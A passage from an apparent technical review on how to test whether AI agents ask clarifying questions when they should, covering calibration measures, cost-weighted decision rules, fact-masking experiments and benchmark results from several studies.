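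Tests with real users can only approximate the comparison, because their conversations cannot be restarted. Jiang and colleagues trained their robot on 134 recorded episodes from a simulated environment. The system learned to predict how much progress follows human help and how much the robot makes alone. This approach needs no restarts, but the cases with help may differ from those without it in ways the log does not record. If operators mainly helped robots in serious trouble, the data would understate the benefit of help.

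Randomisation avoids that problem. As in a micro-randomised trial, an agent could randomly withhold some of the questions it was about to ask and compare the results with those from when it did ask. This would estimate the average effect of asking on real users, including any change in how carefully they check the work, but not the effect on a particular person. The operator would have to exempt questions that guard against disasters, because withholding them would put users at risk.

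## Does the agent ask more when it is less certain?

The uncertainty-tracking test checks whether an agent asks more often on tasks where it would probably fail alone. Unlike the action-change and result-likelihood tests, which require an answer to mask, it also covers tasks on which the agent chose not to ask.

### Running the test

1. Disable asking and have the agent attempt each task. Record whether it succeeds, along with some measure of how certain it was.
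2. Calibrate that measure on separate tasks by finding the success rate that goes with each level of certainty.
3. Sort the tasks into groups by calibrated chance of success.
4. Allow asking again, and plot the share of tasks in each group on which the agent asks.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines a well-calibrated confidence as the probability that the episode will succeed, given the history so far. In the flight example, an agent about to ask for the arrival deadline may correctly put this probability at 100 per cent. With asking disabled, the probability is 70 per cent, and this second figure measures how much the agent needs help.

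The tester should not group tasks by the hidden goal, because the agent would then seem at fault for asking equally often about tasks it can't tell apart. For example, if an agent always books the early flight, tasks from users with a morning deadline would count as easy and the others as hard. Calibration avoids this by averaging over many tasks about which the agent is equally certain.

Counting successes in a few attempts per task also sorts tasks badly. If every task has a true success rate of 0.7 and the agent attempts each one four times, it will succeed in all four on 24 per cent of tasks and in two or fewer on 35 per cent. The tester would then split equally hard tasks into easy and hard groups, and an agent that asks equally often in both would seem insensitive to its own uncertainty. The tester could catch this mistake by using one batch of attempts to form the groups and a second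 batch to measure each group's success rate.

### When help pays

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, studied a simple version of the choice. A model can answer a question itself or pay for an expert's answer, which then counts as its own. A correct answer earns 1 point from either source, and a wrong one earns 0. If the model's own chance of being right is z, the expert's accuracy is a and the total cost of asking is c, the model should ask when

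z < a − c.

Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of being right and can ask an expert who has a 0.95 chance. If the penalty for asking is 0.1, the average reward for asking is 0.85, which is 0.15 more than for answering alone. If the penalty is 0.3, the average reward for asking is 0.65, which is 0.05 less than for answering alone. The model is equally uncertain in both cases, but it should ask only in the first. Asking breaks even at a penalty of 0.25.

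*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule for when an agent should hand a decision to a helper who is always right. The agent should do so when its own chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for an error. If the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for asking, the threshold is 75 per cent.

A user who answers a clarifying question supplies information rather than the finished result, so a is now the agent's own chance of success after asking. Suppose the user gives a usable deadline with probability r, in which case the agent succeeds, and otherwise the agent still has its 0.7 chance. Its success rate after asking is r + 0.7(1 − r), so with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the question is worth asking only if r is above one third.

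### Slope, threshold and regret

The slope measures how quickly asking falls as the chance of success rises. You et al. estimate it with a logistic regression that relates the odds of asking to the odds of being right. A slope of −1 means that doubling the odds of being right halves the odds of asking.

The threshold is the chance of success at which the agent switches from asking to acting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take it to be the point where the agent asks half the time. The threshold error is the distance between this point and the break-even point a − c. Regret is the expected score of the better choice minus that of the choice the agent made, so it is zero for a right decision and larger for worse mistakes.

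Suppose an agent ignores the cost of asking and always shows the pattern in the second column below. The helper is right 95 per cent of the time, and the other columns give the average regret at three costs.

| Chance of success alone | Asking rate | Regret at a cost of 0.1 | Regret at a cost of 0.3 | Regret at a cost of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.840 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.625 |
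| 0.9 | 20% | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.290 |
| Average | 50% | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.585 |

In all three cases, the agent asks more when it is less certain, and the slope is the same. Its threshold for asking is a certainty of 0.7, while the break-even point is 0.85 at the lowest penalty for asking and 0.65 at the middle one. At a penalty of 1.5, even a correct answer from the helper leaves the agent with −0.5, so it should never ask, and its regret is more than ten times as high as at a penalty of 0.1. A tester who plotted asking against certainty at only one penalty would not see that the agent keeps the same threshold when the penalty changes.

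### Measuring certainty

The horizontal axis of the plot needs a number for how certain the agent is, and there are several ways to get one.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Run the task several times and count the successes, or count how often the results agree | An agent that repeats one mistake agrees with itself |
| Stated confidence | Prompt the agent for its chance of success | The number is usually too high |
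| Belief entropy | Prompt the agent for a probability for each possible goal and calculate how spread out they are | The agent may overlook a possibility and look certain |

Successes can be counted in a training environment because it has the correct result. Counting agreements doesn't require the correct result, but it can miss errors. The agent that always books the early flight is wrong for three users in ten, even though its results always agree.

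Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that repeated sampling is too slow and expensive for agents serving users, because it multiplies the work at every step. Many deployed agents must therefore rely on stated confidence instead. When Matsnev tested GPT-5.1 on five sets of tasks, its stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Agents' estimates before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than their estimates when reviewing the finished work, though not always by a significant margin.

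Expected calibration error is the usual summary of such errors. The tester groups predictions by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. GPT-5.1's error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 in Matsnev's tests.

Temperature scaling is a common correction when the model's probabilities are available. It divides the log-probabilities of the options by a constant, the temperature, and converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1. With two options at 0.97 and 0.03, a temperature of 2 lowers the first to 0.85. The tester picks the temperature that best fits a separate set of answers.

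A calibrated confidence measure can still be useless for deciding when to ask. A model that succeeds on 53 per cent of tasks and gives every task a 53 per cent chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it will fail. Testers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

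Errors can also cancel out in an average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated GPT-5-mini's average confidence in its answers at 80 per cent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 per cent. But across individual conditions, its confidence ranged from 38 percentage points too low on loan decisions to 27 points too high on spotting abusive comments.

Measuring an agent's certainty while it works can change its behaviour. Matsnev compared a basic prompt that told the agent to state its confidence with two more elaborate ones. The average success rate over five models and five sets of tasks fell from 28.6 to 27.8 and then 27.0 per cent as the prompts became more elaborate. Measuring certainty separately, with asking disabled, avoids this problem.

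### Seven models and a guaranteed loss

You et al. ran the fullest version of the test so far, on seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 2,291 multiple-choice questions on science, the humanities and social sciences under 54 combinations of three expert accuracy levels (60, 80 and 95 per cent), three fixed fees (0, 0.1 and 0.2 points) and six penalties for waiting (from 0 to 1.5 points).

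The researchers first measured confidence with a prompt that offered no expert. They adjusted the probabilities of the four answers with temperature scaling fitted on 1,000 other questions, which reduced the calibration error to between 0.018 and 0.059. A second prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the costs, and offered consultation as a fifth option. They counted a model as asking if this option was more probable than each of the four answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had used a similar two-stage design to study when models decline to answer. They fitted a confidence threshold of 38.6 per cent for Gemma 27B, below which the model tended to abstain.

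All seven models asked more often when they were less likely to be right. The regression coefficients ranged from −1.367 to −0.516, which means that doubling the odds of being right lowered the odds of asking by 30 to 61 per cent, depending on the model. With no penalty for waiting, the models asked on 38.3 to 97.9 per cent of the tenth of questions where they were least confident, and on 0 to 52.0 per cent of the tenth where they were most confident. On this evidence alone, all seven would pass the uncertainty-tracking test.

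The seven models did much worse when the terms changed. With a waiting penalty of 1.5 points, a correct answer from the expert earns at most −0.5, while a wrong answer from the model earns 0. Asking therefore always scores lower than answering, however confident the model is. The models still asked in 20.8 to 94.1 per cent of cases.

A small penalty for waiting sometimes made models ask more. When the penalty rose from 0 to 0.1, the rule implied that asking should fall by 10.1 to 15.6 percentage points, but in four of the models it rose by 12.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Even with no points at stake, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised asking in five of the seven models, by as much as 23 percentage points.

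The models also barely responded to the expert's stated accuracy. When asking was free and that accuracy rose from 60 to 95 per cent, asking should have risen by 42.0 to 72.4 points under the rule. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

The models struggled partly because they combined the numbers poorly. In a separate exercise without knowledge questions, all seven models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5 per cent of the time. Given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, they chose the better action only 58.5 to 69.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for always making the same choice. When the researchers supplied both expected scores, this rose to between 83.4 and 99.7 per cent. But adding a table of scores to real science questions lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 points under the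 original terms.

These seven models chose with a single token and had reasoning mode switched off, so models that reason before deciding may do better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found some support for this when they told eight models how accurate their prediction was likely to be, then had them either act on the prediction or hand the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7 per cent of the time by default and 87.1 per cent when it reasoned for longer and the prompt stated the costs. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 62.0 and 78.8 per cent, and neither change helped much by itself.

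Models beyond these seven also made loss-making requests. A smaller comparison by You and colleagues covered 46 models from nine developers, including models available only through commercial services. At the highest waiting cost, the asking rate was clearly above 5 per cent in 28 of them and clearly above 50 per cent in 16. The models answered in different formats and some faced only 100 questions at each waiting cost, so the comparison is better evidence that the problem is common than of how the models rank.

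DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found the same pattern. All eight of their models handed over fewer decisions as the stated accuracy rose, but the threshold, the accuracy at which a model handed over half its decisions, ranged from 53 per cent to over 100 per cent. Models with thresholds above 100 per cent would hand over most decisions even when certain to be right. Model size did not predict the threshold.

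An agent can therefore show the correct slope and still make poor decisions. To find out whether it weighs the value of help, a tester has to vary the penalty for asking and the quality of the helper while keeping the tasks the same. One of the penalties should be high enough to outweigh any benefit of asking. For clarifying questions, the tester can vary the helper's quality by changing how often the simulated user gives a usable reply and telling the agent how often to expect one.

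### Training the choice, or moving it outside the model

You and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models to choose better. Their own method takes the model's confidence before training, z, as a fixed number. If q is the model's tendency to ask and A is the expected score from asking, training raises the average of

qA + (1 − q)z,

with penalties for changing the model's answers. They also trained models to imitate the right choice, and to match a graded target that calls for more asking as the advantage of asking grows.

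On new questions under terms like those in training, all three methods reduced regret by 59 to 87 per cent, from between 0.100 and 0.129 points per question to between 0.016 and 0.041. The average threshold error also fell, from about 0.20 to between 0.11 and 0.15. At waiting penalties higher than any in training, regret fell for two of the models but rose for the third, SmolLM3-3B.

Training also made the models less consistent. Asking an expert with 95 per cent accuracy and a penalty of 0.25 gives the same expected score as asking one with 80 per cent accuracy and a penalty of 0.10, so a model that asks in one case should ask in the other. You et al. put such pairs of accuracy and penalty into groups of three with equal expected scores and counted how often a model's three choices differed. They differed in 5 to 10 per cent of groups before training and 11 to 31 per cent after.

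Two control versions of Qwen3-4B were trained, one with the waiting cost fixed and the other with the displayed terms shifted so that they no longer matched the correct choices. Regret still fell by 51 and 56 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the full method. The controls were almost perfectly consistent, but their threshold errors were close to the penalty for a model that never switches as the terms change. Much of the fall in regret may therefore come from learning a better overall rate of asking, without learning to weigh the terms. A model that makes the same choice every time is also perfectly consistent, so consistency is only informative alongside regret and threshold error.

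The alternative is to use an external rule, rather than the model, to decide when to ask. In another experiment, eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions and could call on a larger model that was right 64 per cent of the time. You et al. kept the answers fixed and used a rule to choose between the model's own answer and the larger model's. The rule compared the model's stated confidence, after calibration, with the expected score from asking. It earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices.

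The researchers then replaced the confidence for each question with a single number per model, its average accuracy on other questions. The gain was 0.185 to 0.276 points, so question-level confidence did no better and sometimes did slightly worse. One reason is that in seven of the 18 conditions, the costs were so high that the rule made the same choice for every question, regardless of confidence. In the others, confidence could have helped only if it separated right answers from wrong ones well enough, and one of the models reported the same confidence every time. The gain over the models' own choices shows that comparing costs correctly is valuable, but not that these models can predict which questions they will get wrong.

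### When the agent looks certain but isn't

The test can also fail because of how it measures uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model has to find it among 24 similar ones. The person sees the target pattern but not the pieces, so a phrase like "the pink piece" may fit several of them.

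The researchers compared three measures of certainty on 554 placements by GPT-4.1, of which 53 per cent were correct.

| Measure | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen piece's number | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.644 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.623 |
| Probabilities the model stated for each piece when prompted separately | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.648 |

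Scaling removed the overconfidence but did not make the measure better at identifying mistakes. The differences in AUROC are too small to be significant, and all three values are modest.

Poelitz and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on two harder versions of the task. Vaguer instructions raised the error rate from 0 to 77 per cent and the entropy of the stated probabilities from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, so the models' uncertainty rose with their errors. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19 to 50 per cent, but entropy hardly changed. The models often moved their belief to a single wrong piece instead of spreading it over the similar ones, and they were almost as confident in the wrong piece as in the right one.

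All three models were more likely to hold off placing a piece when their entropy was higher, so a plot of asking against entropy would slope upward, as it should. But entropy only weakly predicted which placements were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66. When pieces looked alike, the models failed more often but were not noticeably more likely to hold off. Plotting asking against measured success would show this problem, which a plot against the models' own entropy would mostly hide. The tester should therefore check that certainty predicts success on each kind of task before using it to form groups.

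The models also asked infrequently. With the pieces shown as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5 per cent of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2 per cent and GPT-5 on 16.7 per cent. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes a related gap in question answering, where models could often recognise an ambiguous query when prompted to judge it but rarely asked about it in ordinary use.

An agent can do harm by acting on a weak signal of uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded moves to 210 people, who said whether they would accept each one. When the model described the piece it had chosen, people accepted 57 per cent of wrong moves and 79 per cent of correct ones. The researchers then added expressions of doubt to some of the moves they knew to be wrong, and acceptance fell to 36 per cent for wrong moves and 74 per cent for correct ones. When they instead used the model's own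 entropy to decide where to express doubt, people accepted 50 per cent of wrong moves and 60 per cent of correct ones. An agent that used the same signal to decide when to ask extra questions would probably place them just as badly.

### How people choose

When deciding whether to ask a question, people seem to consider both how uncertain they are and the drawbacks of acting without an answer. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wants. When the full list was long, participants chose to ask more often if the customer's preference was unclear. When the list was short, uncertainty did not reliably change how often they asked, and they tended to list everything if the preference was unclear.

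The researchers explain this with expected regret, the average amount a person stands to lose by taking the best available action now instead of acting with full information. It equals the value of a question that would remove all uncertainty, before costs. Suppose the customer wants the less likely kind of drink with probability ε, and listing everything lowers the score by δ. Guessing the likelier kind has an expected regret of ε, and listing everything has a regret of δ. The best action therefore has an expected regret equal to the smaller of the two, and the model sets the chance of asking at

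P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp[−τ(expected regret − c)]),

where c is the regret at which a person asks half the time, and τ is how sharply the choice changes around that point.

| Condition | ε | δ | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear preference, long list | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Clear preference, long list | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Unclear preference, short list | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
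| Clear preference, short list | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

The values of ε and δ are the averages that Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted to their data, and the last column is calculated using their averages for τ (3.60) and c (0.18). With a short list, uncertainty has no effect because listing everything is safe and takes little effort. The model fitted the choices better than versions without uncertainty or without cost, although it did not capture a tendency to pick whichever kind of drink the scene mentioned last.

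In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to ask before carrying out an instruction. The rating rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale when the instruction had two possible meanings instead of one, but a third meaning added nothing. It rose by another 4 or 5 points when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door. A good agent's rate of asking may therefore jump when an instruction becomes ambiguous, rather than rise steadily with the number of possible meanings.

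These results don't show that people would pass the test that the seven language models failed. The participants responded to imagined scenes, and Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary the downside of asking.

### Uncertainty that an answer can't remove

Even a well-measured chance of failure is not enough to justify a question, because the answer may not reduce it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of predicting a fair coin flip, where no information available beforehand can raise accuracy above 50 per cent. An agent may also be uncertain because it lacks a skill or a fact that the user can't supply.

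Suppose one agent can't decide between two figures because the user did not name a year, and another can't decide because a table is blurred. Both give each figure a probability of 0.5, so they have the same entropy and the same chance of success. The user can resolve the first case by naming the year, but in the second the request was already clear. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) raises this problem for methods that estimate ambiguity from a model's sampled answers, because those answers vary with the model's lack of knowledge as well as with ambiguity in the request.

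*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) expresses the part that clarification can remove as

H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, C),

where x is the request, Y is the answer, C is the clarification, and H is entropy, averaged in the second term over possible clarifications. For the missing year, this is log 2 − 0 = 0.693 nats. For the blurred table, it is log 2 − log 2 = 0. (Like any measure of information gain, it can still credit a question that changes no decision.)

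Gulati and colleagues removed information from requests for tasks that require software tools, then measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded with and without that information. When the goal was missing, the success rate was 0.40, compared with 0.80 for the complete request. When a rule or limit was missing, the rate was 0.12 either way. An agent that asked most where it was most likely to fail would concentrate its questions on tasks with a missing rule or limit, where the complete request did not raise the success rate. Designers of a training environment can avoid this error by measuring success with and without the missing information and plotting the asking rate against the difference.

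How much an answer helps the agent also depends on what the agent knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both should find out which film the user means, but if it knows only the 2016 film, the reply "1967" won't help it give a better answer.

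The scoring rule can change this verdict. Suppose the two films are equally likely and a correct answer scores 1. If a wrong answer scores 0, a model that knows only the newer film averages 0.5 whether it asks or not. If a wrong answer scores −1 and admitting ignorance scores 0, the model averages 0 by answering at once and 0.5 by asking first, because it can admit ignorance when the user means the older film.

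Matsnev tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by prompting alone. The agent reports how sure it is of its next action, and separately how incomplete the request is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It must ask if the second number reaches 0.5. Five models were tested on household tasks, half of which had a detail removed, and their decisions to ask were given a score that penalises both missed and unneeded questions. Their average score was 73 per cent higher than with a prompt for a single confidence value. The result depended heavily on the threshold. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48 per cent of the incomplete household requests at a threshold of 0.5 and under 4 per cent at 0.75. On shopping tasks, most of its questions were about instructions that were already complete.

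## Was the question unneeded, or was the answer not used?

A question can fail to raise an agent's success rate for several reasons. The agent may have already known enough, or asked about something that was irrelevant or that the user couldn't answer. It may also have ignored a useful reply, or understood the reply but made a later mistake, such as entering the wrong date. Each reason calls for a different change in training. An agent that asks needlessly should ask less, while an agent that ignores useful answers should keep asking and learn to use them. No single test separates all these cases, but together the tests separate most of them.

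### Reading the tests together

The table shows the results each explanation should produce. It assumes that a frozen model scores the correct result and that the tester blocks the question in one branch. The last row describes a single episode, and the other rows show averages over many episodes.

| Success without asking | Result-likelihood score | Action-change score | Gain in paired continuations | Likely explanation |
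|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | The agent already knew enough |
| Low | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | The question was badly aimed, or the user could not answer it |
| Low | Positive | About 0 | About 0 | The agent ignored the answer |
| Low | Positive | Positive | About 0 | The agent used the answer but failed at a later step |
| Low | Positive | Positive | Negative | The agent misunderstood the answer |
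| Low | Positive | About 0 | Positive | The agent used the answer, but not in its next action |
| High for this user, lower for others | Positive | About 0 | About 0 | The answer confirmed the agent's choice |

When an answer confirms the agent's default choice, the outcome doesn't show whether the agent used the answer. Suppose an agent books the early flight unless it learns that the user needs the late one, and the user reports a morning deadline. The frozen model's probability for the early flight rises from 0.7 to 1, but the booking and score stay the same. An agent that ignores every answer would produce identical results with this user. To distinguish the two agents, the tester can keep the history, change the hidden goal to that of a user who needs the late flight, and run the question again. The agent that uses answers will now book the late flight.

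The other rows can also be misleading. A frozen scorer may lack something the agent knows, so the agent may not have needed the answer even if the likelihood score is positive. A later mistake reduces the gain to zero only if the agent makes it nearly every time. The simplest way to check for such a mistake is to give the agent the complete request. If it still fails, the missing information was not the main problem.

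### Removing a known fact

Experimenters can establish whether a question is needed by removing a fact from a complete task. Toles, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Alexpaca* with HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and called the technique fact-level masking. One task is to say when the composer of *Persian Surgery Dervishes* was born. The text names the composer as Terry Riley, and the experimenters delete the sentence with his date of birth. The model under test then asks a question. A second model replies with whichever of about 40 sentences fits the question best, and a third answers the trivia question with and without that reply.

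A task may not need a fact that was deleted from it, even if the fact is relevant. In the later version of this work, *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, Toles, Huang and Yu (2025) found that at least one of the available replies improved the result in only about 28 per cent of the masked tasks. They explain that the deleted fact may be unnecessary because another sentence contains the same information, or because the answering model has memorised the fact or reaches the right answer through a lucky association. Sometimes the dataset had wrongly marked the deleted sentence as relevant.

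Whether a fact is needed also depends on the model. Deleting one sentence lowered GPT-4o's score by 9.2 points and the score of the much smaller Flan-T5-Large by 22.0. Toles and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had memorised large parts of Wikipedia.

*LHAW* applies the same idea to long tasks, including office work, code repair and jobs that require many software tools. A language model finds details in the request that could be removed, and the pipeline deletes one or two of them. Agents then attempt the shortened task several times. *LHAW* calls the missing detail outcome-critical if every attempt fails, benign if every attempt succeeds, and divergent if the results vary. The researchers discard a task if the deletion turned it into a different but complete request. For example, removing the age range from a request to find users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request to find all users, which an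 agent would have no reason to question.

These labels are rough when based on only a few attempts. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time without the detail has a 34 per cent chance of failing three attempts in a row.

On benign tasks, a tester can count unneeded questions directly. *LHAW* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.99 questions per attempt on outcome-critical tasks when the prompt described the user as a supervisor waiting to help, and 0.22 on benign tasks when it described a busy executive. Over 300 attempts at all kinds of task, the model asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. Asking raised the average share of completed checkpoints by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. The supervisor's additional 142 questions therefore added 8.9 points, about half as much per question as the 124 put to the executive.

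### Four conditions

Comparing success with and without the missing fact shows how much the fact matters, but not why an agent that is allowed to ask questions still falls short. To find out why, the tester needs a condition that gives the agent a good question and its answer, so that it doesn't have to think of the question itself. Suppose an agent attempts the same tasks under four conditions, with these invented success rates.

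| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The fact is absent and the agent cannot ask | 40% |
| The fact is absent and the agent may ask | 55% |
| The fact is absent and the tester inserts a good question and its answer | 70% |
| The fact is in the request | 80% |

The gaps between these rates measure different things.

| Gap | Size in points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 80 − 40 | 40 | The cost of the missing fact to this agent |
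| 55 − 40 | 15 | The gain from the agent's own questions |
| 70 − 55 | 15 | The loss from not asking, or from asking badly |
| 80 − 70 | 10 | The loss from getting the fact in a reply instead of in the request |
| 100 − 80 | 20 | Failures that remain even with the fact |

Asking for the fact would have been almost pointless if the agent had succeeded 79 per cent of the time without it. If the agent had succeeded only 42 per cent of the time with the inserted answer, the fact would still have mattered, but the agent would have been failing to use it.

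The 15-point gap between 55 and 70 per cent can come from not asking or from asking poor questions. Suppose the agent asks a good question in half its episodes and nothing in the rest. If the two halves are equally hard, its success rate should be 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 per cent, so not asking would explain the whole gap. If it asks in every episode and still reaches only 55 per cent, the problem is the wording or timing of its questions.

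The last 10 points could also have more than one cause. The reply may be less complete than the original request, the exchange may use up turns, or the agent may pay less attention to facts that come late. A tester could move the exact words of the reply into the opening request. A rise from 70 to 80 per cent would show that the reply contained enough information and that the loss came from how the agent received it.

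In a small test, the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With independent results, its standard error is about 6 points with 100 tasks in each condition and about 3 points with 400.

Toles and colleagues summarise such results as recovery, the share of the lost score that asking restores:

recovery = 100 × (score with the reply − score without the fact) / (score with the fact − score without the fact).

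In the invented example, the agent's own questions recover 37.5 per cent and the inserted question recovers 75 per cent. In 400 of the HotpotQA tasks, the score for overlap with the correct answer was 53.0 without the deleted fact and 71.7 with it. Questions written by one of the researchers raised the score from 53.0 to 68.8, recovering 84 per cent, while GPT-4o's questions raised it to 61.6, recovering 46 per cent. The researcher's questions scored only 2.9 points below the complete text. If they stand in for the inserted good question, GPT-4o lost 7.2 points through its choice of question.

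*LHAW* has three of the four conditions. On a set of tool-use tasks called MCP-Atlas, with three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47 per cent of the shortened tasks without a user and 78 per cent when it could ask. It completed 100 per cent of the original tasks, so asking recovered 58 per cent of the loss. The 100 per cent was guaranteed, because the researchers had selected tasks that this model could complete in at least one of three attempts. On a fresh run, the rate on the original tasks would probably be lower and the recovery higher.

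In the same work, Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on code repair, yet its average share of passed checkpoints was 7.0 points higher when it had the tool for asking. That difference must be due to chance or the altered prompt. A tester should therefore check that success rose in the episodes where the agent asked, and not only in the condition where it was able to ask.

### Questions that miss

Without the inserted question, the 22 points that Opus 4.5 failed to recover could be due to poor questions or unused answers. *LHAW* used a language model as a judge to label the faults in every attempt that included a question. Depending on the agent, the judge found badly targeted questions in 35 to 47 per cent of these attempts, answers that the agent failed to integrate in 7 to 15 per cent, and misinterpreted replies in 8 to 30 per cent. This suggests that badly targeted questions were the larger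 problem, but the judge only read the transcripts, which are weak evidence of whether an agent used an answer.

Some badly aimed questions ask for information the agent already has. In one HotpotQA task, GPT-4o had a text stating that Roger Egeberg had served in the Nixon administration. It needed the dates of that presidency, but it asked which president Egeberg had served under.

Even a question that obtains the deleted sentence may not improve the result. Toles and colleagues trained a small model, Alexpaca, on its own questions that had retrieved the deleted sentence. In 400 test tasks, Alexpaca obtained that sentence 189 times and GPT-4o 145 times, but Alexpaca's questions improved the final answer in 72 tasks and GPT-4o's in 80. Sometimes a different sentence contained the useful information, and sometimes the deleted sentence wasn't needed.

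Khebour and Krishnaswamy report a case in which questions lowered the reward without improving accuracy. They gave the same untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two different prompts for their shopping task. In Direct Answer, they told it to name an object immediately. In Natural Behavior, they told it only that it was a shopping assistant and should respond to the customer, without mentioning that it had to identify an object. Direct Answer earned an average reward of 0.584 with an accuracy of 79.2 per cent. Natural Behavior asked 0.79 questions per episode and earned 0.486 with an accuracy of 78.2 per cent. The penalty for questions accounts for about 0.08 of the difference in reward, and the lower accuracy for the other 0.02.

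Nearly a third of the episodes were ambiguous, so the model did have reason to ask. Under the Natural Behavior prompt, it asked no question in 74 per cent of those episodes, yet it asked in 52 per cent of the episodes where only one object fitted. Most of the questions counted under the scoring rules were offers to add something to the cart or to help in some other way. When another prompt made the same model ask one question in every episode before answering, accuracy rose to 89.2 per cent and the reward to 0.684, even though about two thirds of those questions were unneeded.

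With that prompt, the model was right 78 per cent of the time in episodes where one well-chosen question was enough, compared with 99.6 per cent for a version trained to imitate an ideal questioner. The prompted model may have asked about the wrong attribute or misused the reply. Inserting the ideal question and its answer would show which.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy know how many questions each episode requires, so when an agent starts asking less, they can also tell whether it has dropped questions it needed. In one of their five GRPO runs, the agent stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84 per cent of the episodes that required more, so the questions it had dropped were useful.

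### Which missing facts matter

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, used descriptions of real software bugs to study what an agent should ask about when it can't ask about everything. They removed different kinds of information from the descriptions, and a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent over 700 shortened versions. They then used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of information contributed. A Shapley value is the average change in predicted success from adding one kind of information to different combinations of the others.

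Error details, such as the message the program printed, had the highest value at 0.183, compared with 0.098 for details of how to implement the fix and 0.057 for a description of the expected behaviour. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is tentative. The researchers argue that the information people leave out most often is not the most useful, but their paper is inconsistent about which information that is. The table lists error details, missing from 65 per cent of descriptions, while the text lists expected behaviour.

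How much a kind of information helps also depends on the task. In *LHAW*'s tool-use tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the request lacked background context, and being able to ask added nothing, though there were only twelve such tasks. When a rule or limit was missing, it succeeded 37 per cent of the time, and asking added 41 points. In Gulati and colleagues' tool tasks, by contrast, restoring a missing rule or limit made no difference.

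Vijayvargiya and colleagues used their estimates to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. Training rewarded questions that were about valuable information, that the user could answer, and that did not repeat the description or one another. GPT-5 played the user. The coding agent stayed the same throughout, so the comparison measures only the effect of the questions.

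| Who asked | Questions per task | Success rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% | 69% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% | 75% |
| Nobody, with the complete description | 0 | 41.6% | 100% |

CLARITI solved only three more of the 250 tasks than GPT-5, so it is safer to say that the two did equally well and that CLARITI asked 41 per cent fewer questions. Error details were the subject of 26 per cent of its questions, compared with 10 per cent of GPT-5's. The researchers say that CLARITI reached 88 per cent of the performance achieved with a complete description. That figure is higher than the 75 per cent recovery because it includes the tasks the coding agent could solve without any questions.

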